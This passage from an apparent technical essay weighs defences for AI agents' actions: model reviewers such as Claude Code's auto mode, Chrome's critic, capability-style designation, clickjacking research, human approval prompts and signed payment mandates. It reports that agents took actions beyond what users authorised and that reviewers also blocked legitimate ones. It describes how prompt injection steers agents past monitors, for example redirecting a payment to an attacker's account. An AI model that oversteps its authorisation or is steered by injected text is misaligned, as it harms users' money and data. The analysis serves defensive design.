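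A user can overrule a denial, but only for one more attempt at that exact action. The reviewer then reviews the action again, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy does not let users permit that kind of action. This keeps the reviewer from treating one approval as a general permission, the mistake behind most of the misses Anthropic examined.

### Tests with attackers

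In August 2026, Anthropic published two outside tests of auto mode. The AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The share of all attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

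Part of that improvement could reflect tuning to attacks that Anthropic had seen, since the total includes them. Apollo also kept a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version's miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new version's would be about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic does not give the number of attacks or say whether it paid Apollo.

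Anthropic commissioned the second test from a company called Trajectory Labs. It used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times per model. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, out of 720 attempts on each. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The zero success rate is weak evidence about the reviewer. With no reviewer or other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The ten runs of each scenario are also far from independent. If we count each scenario once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

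The Codex result is more informative. Without the sandbox or the reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, so the two together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test doesn't show how many of those the reviewer stopped.

Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, and did not adapt them to any of the tested models or reviewers. It also used its own connection to the browser, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. The tests used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

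### When the user never stated the limit

More recent results look much worse. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex. It used 128 tasks that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had created to stress-test auto mode. The requests were deliberately vague about which jobs, services or files the agent could touch.

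Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions, and none blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's 54% is very uncertain. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, its reviewer approved 10 and then 16.

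Few of these approvals came from misreading the request, since 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the user never says so. We could reasonably say that the reviewer had no way to know this rule, or that a careful reviewer would refuse to approve the deletion when nobody has said whose files the agent may delete. Anthropic's instructions seem to require refusal, since they count whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised.

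Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and submitted the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Overreaching actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

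Both kinds of error fell, which could not have happened if the reviewer had only become stricter. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not have the same effect. Codex and Qwen Code approved slightly more overreaching actions. Claude Code approved only one, but this was because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the review and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

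*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for small models built to apply written policies. When examples made the policy's boundaries explicit, the share of violations caught by one of these models, Perplexity Decider, rose from 86.4% to 98.5%, and its false alarm rate fell from 1.12% to 0.37%.

The agents also improved when the limits were stated. None of the three proposed an overreaching action when they repeated all 128 tasks. But Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete and correct. A real user would have to think of them, or the system would have to ask. These tests included no attacks on the agents' reviewers, but an attacker could also exploit a missing limit.

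Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do, and some of the remaining errors came from its rules for combining these ratings. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible, even though the user had in effect ruled them out.

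Reviewers made other errors because they could not read the tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in an earlier tool result. In a test given to nine models, with the limits stated, reviewers approved 60% of overreaching cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for hiding tool results. Anthropic found that a reviewer did worse on overreaching actions when it could read the tool results and the agent's prose, but it added both at once, so the prose may have caused the decline. Ordinary code could resolve much of the conflict by looking up the job's owner and passing only that fact to the reviewer. Anthropic already does something similar when it tells the reviewer whether a repository is public.

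Models often lack the facts they need to judge authority, and they don't always use those facts correctly when they have them. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of identical requests, one authorised and one not. Without further information, the models handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs. When the answer depended on who had written a document, telling the models its source raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 6.2% to 49.6%. In confused-deputy cases, telling them which permissions applied raised it from 4.9% to 51.8%. Missing information therefore explained a large part of the problem, but models that had it still failed on about half the pairs. Some refused legitimate requests just because the data was sensitive.

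### Chrome's critic and origin sets

Google's browser agent gives its reviewer the least input. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If the critic rejects an action, the agent must replan, and the user can take over after repeated failures.

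Chrome also limits where the agent can act. An origin is, roughly, a website's address, and browsers have long used origins to keep one site from reading another's data. The agent may only read some origins, but may read, click and type on others. On a shopping task, it might read a recipe site and fill a basket at a supermarket, but a malicious recipe could not send it to the user's bank. A separate component, which does not read untrusted web content, decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task. At first, Google released a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

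Origin sets can limit the damage when the critic makes a mistake, because an agent that an attacker controls still cannot reach unrelated sites. They do not prevent harmful actions on relevant sites. Chrome is designed to ask the user to confirm purchases, payments and messages, or to complete the last step themselves. Parker gives no error rates for the critic or for the component that approves origins, so we cannot compare them with auto mode or Auto-review.

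### What an attacker can still influence

Parker writes that web content cannot poison the critic directly. We can state this more exactly in the notation used earlier. Suppose a reviewer always gives the same answer to the same input and reads only the user's request u and the proposed action a. The set of permitted actions is then

G(u) = {a : the reviewer allows a, given u}

Untrusted content c does not appear in this definition, so the design satisfies noninterference. As with rules fixed in advance, a malicious page can still lead the agent to propose any action in G(u), including every action the reviewer would wrongly allow. Such a reviewer's miss rate gives some indication of how much of G(u) the user did not authorise.

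Auto mode departs from this ideal because its reviewer also reads the agent's earlier tool calls, which untrusted content may have influenced. The reviewer needs those calls to tell, for example, that a harmless-looking command runs a file the agent just wrote. The separation also depends on correct labels. If a coding agent mistakenly records outside text as the user's, that text becomes part of u.

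Arguments can also contain an attacker's choices, as they could with Shavit's reviewing model. Narrow metadata leaves less room for persuasive text, but it also makes different actions look alike. A reviewer told only that the agent is trying to pay a supplier could not distinguish the supplier's account from a thief's.

Even the complete text of a call may not reveal its effect, because a command can start a program whose behaviour depends on other files. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no reviewer. The agent and the reviewer used models from other companies, so the figures do not describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But a better model would have faced the same problem whenever it had not read the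 harmful code.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows the reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. The reviewer can therefore judge a command by its observed effects instead of guessing them. With Caper as the reviewer inside Claude Code and the same models, harm fell to 6.9%. In its standalone form, Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper works only for effects it can contain and reverse, and Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it.

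A bank transfer can't be tried and undone in this way. In the invoice task, auto mode's reviewer would see the user's request to pay the supplier and a call that pays €4,200 to account B, but not the supplier record that lists account A. A reviewer like OpenAI's could read the record and the email. It might notice the mismatch, or it might accept the email's explanation for it. Chrome would try to get the user to confirm the payment, so the outcome would depend on whether the user noticed that the account was wrong.

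## Is an explicit act by the user a safer signal than inferred intent?

If Chrome asks the user to confirm the payment to account B, the outcome depends on the user's click rather than on a model's guess about what the user wants. The click seems like better evidence because it comes from the user, but the system still has to decide what the click authorised, and that depends on what the user could see at the time.

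### Choosing a file as permission to open it

Most permission prompts ask the user to approve something a program is trying to do. Researchers in capability-based security avoided many of these prompts by treating a choice the user makes anyway as permission.

CapDesk, an experimental desktop built on capabilities, used a powerbox, a trusted process that could reach all of the user's files. Ordinary programs started with access to almost none of them. When the user clicked "Open" in one, the powerbox displayed the file chooser, and the program got access only to the file the user picked.

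Polaris, which Hewlett-Packard's researchers gave to testers in 2005, brought the powerbox to Windows XP without changing Windows or its applications. It ran each program in a restricted account. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file to a folder the account could access, opened the copy in Excel under that account, and kept it synchronized with the original. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but could not search the user's other files. By double-clicking, the user both identified the file and granted the right to use it, unlike when typing a file name at Tymshare.

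At least 25 people used the first version of Polaris, mostly without noticing it, and its developers reported that several of them escaped harm when a virus ran. The trial was small, and the developers were describing their own system. Polaris also didn't limit network access, so a virus could still have sent the open document to somebody else.

This design is now common on Macs. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, the operating system shows the open and save panels in a separate process and extends the app's access to whatever the user selects. If the user selects a folder, the app gains access to everything inside it, including nested folders, so someone who picks a folder to save time may grant access to much more than the one file they had in mind. The app can also store a bookmark that lets it return to the selected item after a restart.

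### Designation and admonition

Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, calls this approach security by designation and contrasts it with security by admonition, in which the system warns the user or asks for confirmation. Under designation, the user starts the exchange and so knows why the program needs the authority, but a user may lack the context to judge a request that the program starts. Yee adds that interrupting people with prompts trains them to dismiss them quickly and carelessly.

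On this view, designers should ask how someone specified an action, rather than whether the action is acceptable. If the user specified it by choosing something on the screen, the designer can have software the user trusts handle that choice, and let the choice grant the authority. For example, selecting a name from the system's address book could give a mail program the right to write to that person. A worm in the program could not then mail itself to anyone else.

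An act of designation is a safe signal only if it distinguishes between the things the user might intend. Double-clicking displays a document but runs a program with full access to the user's account, so people who meant only to read an email attachment started worms such as MyDoom. Yee rejects asking the user a question before every program starts, and instead suggests that double-clicking should run only programs in the Applications folder and display anything stored elsewhere.

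Tracing an agent's action back to the user's original choice often fails. A proposed payment may lead back to "sort out my invoices", which designates no account, or to an email the user did not write. A payment screen could let the user designate the account by picking the supplier from their own records, which would supply account A. A new supplier would not be on the list, so the system would have to ask the user a question, a form of what Yee calls admonition, which he accepts where designation is not feasible.

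### A display and an input that programs cannot fake

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extended designation from files to cameras, location, text messages and other resources. Their system provides access control gadgets, buttons that an app can place in its own window but cannot draw or press. When the user presses a camera gadget, a trusted component immediately takes one picture and passes it to the app. The app therefore can't save the permission for later, when the camera may be pointing at something else.

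The press is good evidence only if the user saw the real button and really pressed it, so the operating system has to guarantee both:

- **Display.** The app cannot alter the gadget or cover any part of it. The gadget must be opaque, and it does not respond until it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds.
- **Input.** Only a physical device, such as a mouse or touchscreen, can press the gadget. No app can generate clicks for another app, and the operating system shows its own cursor over the gadget.

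The user must also know who will receive the permission. An advertisement inside a news page could imitate the page's design and trick a reader into sharing their location with the advertiser instead of the newspaper. For this reason, only the outermost app or page may contain a working gadget by default. A fake gadget is less of a concern because pressing it doesn't grant any permission.

Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed access to resources only in direct response to something the user did. Android nevertheless gave each app permanent access to every resource it had requested at installation. With some changes to the other nine, only five apps would have needed permanent access. The researchers also classified 70 known browser vulnerabilities involving users' resources and judged that their design would have eliminated 61. These figures come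 from the designers' analysis of existing software, not from attacks on the finished system.

An app can still mislead a user into pressing a genuine gadget. Roesner and colleagues imagine a tic-tac-toe game that uses location buttons as its circles. The player would see and press a genuine gadget while thinking about the game.

Browsers have begun to adopt parts of this design. Chrome's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes a location button that a website can include but the browser controls. The browser requires readable colours, forbids transparency and limits the button's size. Minutes from W3C (2023), a web standards body, give a reason for further protection, which is that users can hardly trust anything below the "line of death", the boundary between the browser's own controls and the page's content. In the proposal discussed there, pressing the button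 therefore opened a second display over a darkened page.

In Chrome's trials of an earlier version, one property website had 20% more successful location requests. This shows that more people completed the process, but not that more of them understood what they were granting.

Browser agents, such as those that pressed consent buttons in Hossen's tests, undermine the requirement for trusted input because a website cannot determine from a click alone whether a person made it. Explicit approval has to happen somewhere the agent cannot act, such as in an operating system prompt or on a separate phone, because otherwise the agent could give the approval itself.

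### When a real click means something else

Clickjacking defeats the display requirement by hiding or changing what the user's real click does. *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) classifies these attacks by whether the user is wrong about the button itself, the position of the pointer, or what is under the pointer at the moment of the click. For instance, a page might cover the recipient and amount of a payment but leave the "Pay" button showing. If the user clicked it, the payment company would receive a valid request that the user had approved without seeing those details.

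To measure how well such attacks work, Huang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants received 25 cents to complete an "interactive task" and did not know it concerned security. The researchers randomly assigned them to 27 groups, each with a different combination of simulated attack and defence. They analysed data from 2,064 participants, after excluding people who had taken part before and those whose Facebook login they could not confirm.

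The three attacks had headline success rates of 43%, 47% and 98%. The table shows how many people clicked the sensitive button with no defence and with one of the strongest defences against each attack.

| What the attack exploited | What the click would have granted | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Belief about the pointer's position | Use of the webcam | 31 of 72 | 2 of 70 |
| Timing of a double click | Access to Google data | 43 of 90 | 0 of 88 |
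| Both, during a fast game | A Facebook "Like" | 83 of 84 | 45 of 71 |

The webcam attack's success rate probably understates the danger, because the attack relied on people wanting to skip a video advertisement, and only about half of a comparison group tried to. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack deceived 84% of those who tried.

The 98% figure needs careful interpretation because 83 of 84 people also clicked the button in a version of the game with no clickjacking, perhaps because they wanted to finish quickly and win a $100 prize. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for people who had clicked without realising it. When they counted only clicks made the first time the pointer reached the button, the attack succeeded against 78 of 84 people without a defence and one of 71 with it. But when they used a survey to exclude people who said they had clicked knowingly, 25 of the remaining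 38 still counted as victims under the same defence. The defence's measured success therefore depends heavily on how researchers decide what a person meant by a click.

Websites could already partly defend themselves by refusing to appear inside another page. This doesn't suit buttons meant to appear on other people's pages, such as Facebook's. Huang and colleagues proposed that websites mark their sensitive buttons and that browsers accept a click on one only if the user could see the button and the pointer properly and had time to react. Checking what was visible added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click. The prototype did not include the pointer protections, which the researchers simulated for the study.

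W3C then began work on a specification based on this proposal. In 2014, researchers showed that five new attacks could exploit the limits of human perception to bypass the specification completely, with success rates from 20% to 99%. Even when a browser guarantees that the right pixels were on the screen for long enough, the user may not have perceived them.

### Approving an agent's actions

An agent's approval prompts can fail even without hidden buttons. They are what Yee calls admonition, because the agent starts the exchange, and a long task can produce dozens of them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of these requests are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the figure does not prove that users are careless.

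To see how people respond to a harmful permission request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

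They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, from which we can work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

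The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. In this study, adding a human prompt to the automatic review would have interrupted people throughout but provided almost no extra protection.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. Fatigue therefore explains part of the problem, but testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session.

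With this many testers, random sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a much larger source of doubt, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. People might pay more attention on a real project, or less after months of approving routine commands. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which may favor an automatic reviewer. In Anthropic's earlier test, the same reviewer missed 17% of the real overreaching actions. The study also doesn't compare how often testers and the reviewer refused harmless commands.

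Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This supports the result of the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic study their data.

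Users examine plans more closely than requests for individual permissions. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permissions. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it concerns the result they want, so it is closer to their own decision than a shell command is. The rejections show that people read plans, but many may have come from users who preferred a different approach, so they don't show that people would notice a dangerous step.

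The results weaken the case for any design that relies on a person to catch what the software missed. Progent's perfect record under human review, for example, depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never approve a malicious address.

### One decision that lasts

Users who tire of prompts can save an allow rule. Approving one command lets it run once. Saving a rule changes what the agent may do from then on. If P is the set of tool calls that need no approval and M(r) is the set of calls that match rule r, saving the rule gives a new set:

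P′ = P ∪ M(r)

The user has usually seen only one call in M(r), the one in the prompt. In the invoice task, approving a payment of €4,200 to account A authorises only that call. A rule that always allows the payment tool authorises payments of any amount to any account, including accounts the user has never heard of.

The user also approves the rule without knowing the circumstances in which the agent will later use it. A user may read the prompt carefully, see a harmless command, and save a rule that looks sensible. Weeks later, a hostile document may lead the agent to make another call that the rule permits. The original prompt could not have revealed that document. The no-widening condition does not prevent the call, because the saved rule is now a trusted record and everything it permits is part of the baseline.

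Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs other programs. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter rule names only one program, but that program can run almost any code the agent writes. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands at some time, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

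Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules without deleting them. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, by which time the user may have long forgotten them.

The user might not even choose what the rule covers. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that content in a code repository can influence which lasting permissions an agent asks the user to approve. A prompt about one action should therefore offer approval of only that action, and the user should initiate any lasting rule from a separate screen. *Trident* separates one-time approvals from lasting rules in this way.

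Some standing permission is unavoidable, since the owner of an agent that backs up files every night will often be asleep and unable to approve each backup. Roesner and colleagues suggest that the user approve a schedule along with the resource, so that the app gets access only at the chosen times or places. An allow rule with an expiry date and fixed arguments would apply the same principle to an agent.

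### Signing a statement of intent

The user's absence is a bigger problem with shopping agents, because a user may want the agent to buy something days later, when the price falls. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what the user has authorised. If anyone alters a mandate after the user signs it, the signature no longer matches. The AP2 overview describes an Intent Mandate, which records the conditions under which an agent may buy something, particularly when the user is not present.

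The *Security and Privacy Considerations* for the AP2 payment protocol assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and requires everyone to treat all language models and agents as potential attackers. Other parties check a signed mandate instead of trusting the agent's account of what the user wants. The merchant verifies that the agent has approval to buy the particular items, and the payment processor verifies that the payment is authorised for that checkout. Each payment mandate must refer to its checkout, so a thief who steals one cannot use it for an unrelated purchase.

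These checks address forged and altered signals, and they provide firmer evidence in a dispute than a model's interpretation of a conversation. But they begin after the user has signed, and the signature proves only that the holder of the user's key approved a text, not that the text describes what the person wanted.

AP2 assigns that problem to a Trusted Surface, a part of the interface that everyone trusts to obtain the user's informed consent before the user signs. Roesner and colleagues required the same of their gadgets, but the requirement is harder to meet in AP2 because a mandate for a future purchase may contain conditions on the product, seller, price and date, while a camera button has one simple meaning. AP2 also allows one entity to play several roles. If a company supplied both the shopping agent and the Trusted Surface, it would have to keep anything the agent wrote from affecting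 what the user saw.

Accurate conditions can still leave a lot of choice. If a user signs a mandate for running shoes costing up to €100, hundreds of pairs may qualify, and an attacker can influence the agent's choice among them without breaking the mandate. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that used AP2 and found that injected text could change how it ranked products and make it expose the user's data, despite the signed mandates. Changing the ranking affects the choice among permitted products, much as the false review steered the choice of hotel. Exposing data involves no payment, so a payment mandate does not prevent it. These results don't show a flaw in the signatures, but they do show that the signatures cover little of a shopping agent's behaviour.

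Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* identifies both false mandates and manipulation of the agent as risks. Its recommendations include keeping signing keys in protected hardware and setting time limits on Intent Mandates. Protected hardware makes the key harder to steal, but it will still sign a misleading text if the user approves it. A time limit helps in either case by shortening the period in which anyone can use the mandate.

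Ordinary software behaviour can also cause a mandate for one purchase to produce two. Agents retry requests that seem to have failed, and several may work at once. A payment system has to prevent these duplicates, even though each request could look valid when checked alone, as with the repeated €4,200 payment.

### Which acts are strong evidence?

An explicit act helps most when it gives the system information it lacks. The reviewers tested on vague requests often failed because nobody had stated a limit, and adding one sentence corrected most of their errors. Picking a file or a supplier also adds missing information. A user who answers an approval prompt is usually checking a proposal the software has already made rather than adding information, and in Anthropic's study a model did this checking much better than people did.

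The act should also be specific. If a user approves "payments" instead of selecting the account to pay, anyone who can influence the agent can choose where the money goes. Deliberately approving a folder, an interpreter rule or a loosely worded mandate can likewise permit things the user never considered.

A trusted display must show facts that matter to the decision and come from a source the attacker cannot write to. A payment screen could display account B correctly, with a genuine button that only the user can press, and still lead to theft if the email supplied the number, because the user would have no reason to object. If the screen also showed that the supplier record lists account A, the user could see the conflict without remembering an account number.

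Time limits matter because the user judges the situation as it is when they act. Approval for a payment should cover only that payment. A permission that has to last longer should still expire, and the user should be able to find and revoke it without waiting for another prompt.

Finally, such requests should be rare, so other controls must handle routine actions. A sandbox can permit harmless work without a request, and a reviewer can stop many of the dangerous exceptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But making requests rare is weak protection by itself, because Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining requests must also be ones that a person can answer.

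When paying a new supplier, a user cannot reliably answer "Allow this payment?" because the invoice does not show whether the account is genuine. The system could instead ask the user to call the supplier, using a phone number that did not come from the email or invoice, and enter the account number they hear. It could then permit one payment to that account, up to the order price, and reject the invoice if its account number differs. This takes longer than clicking "Approve", but the account number would come from the call instead of the email.
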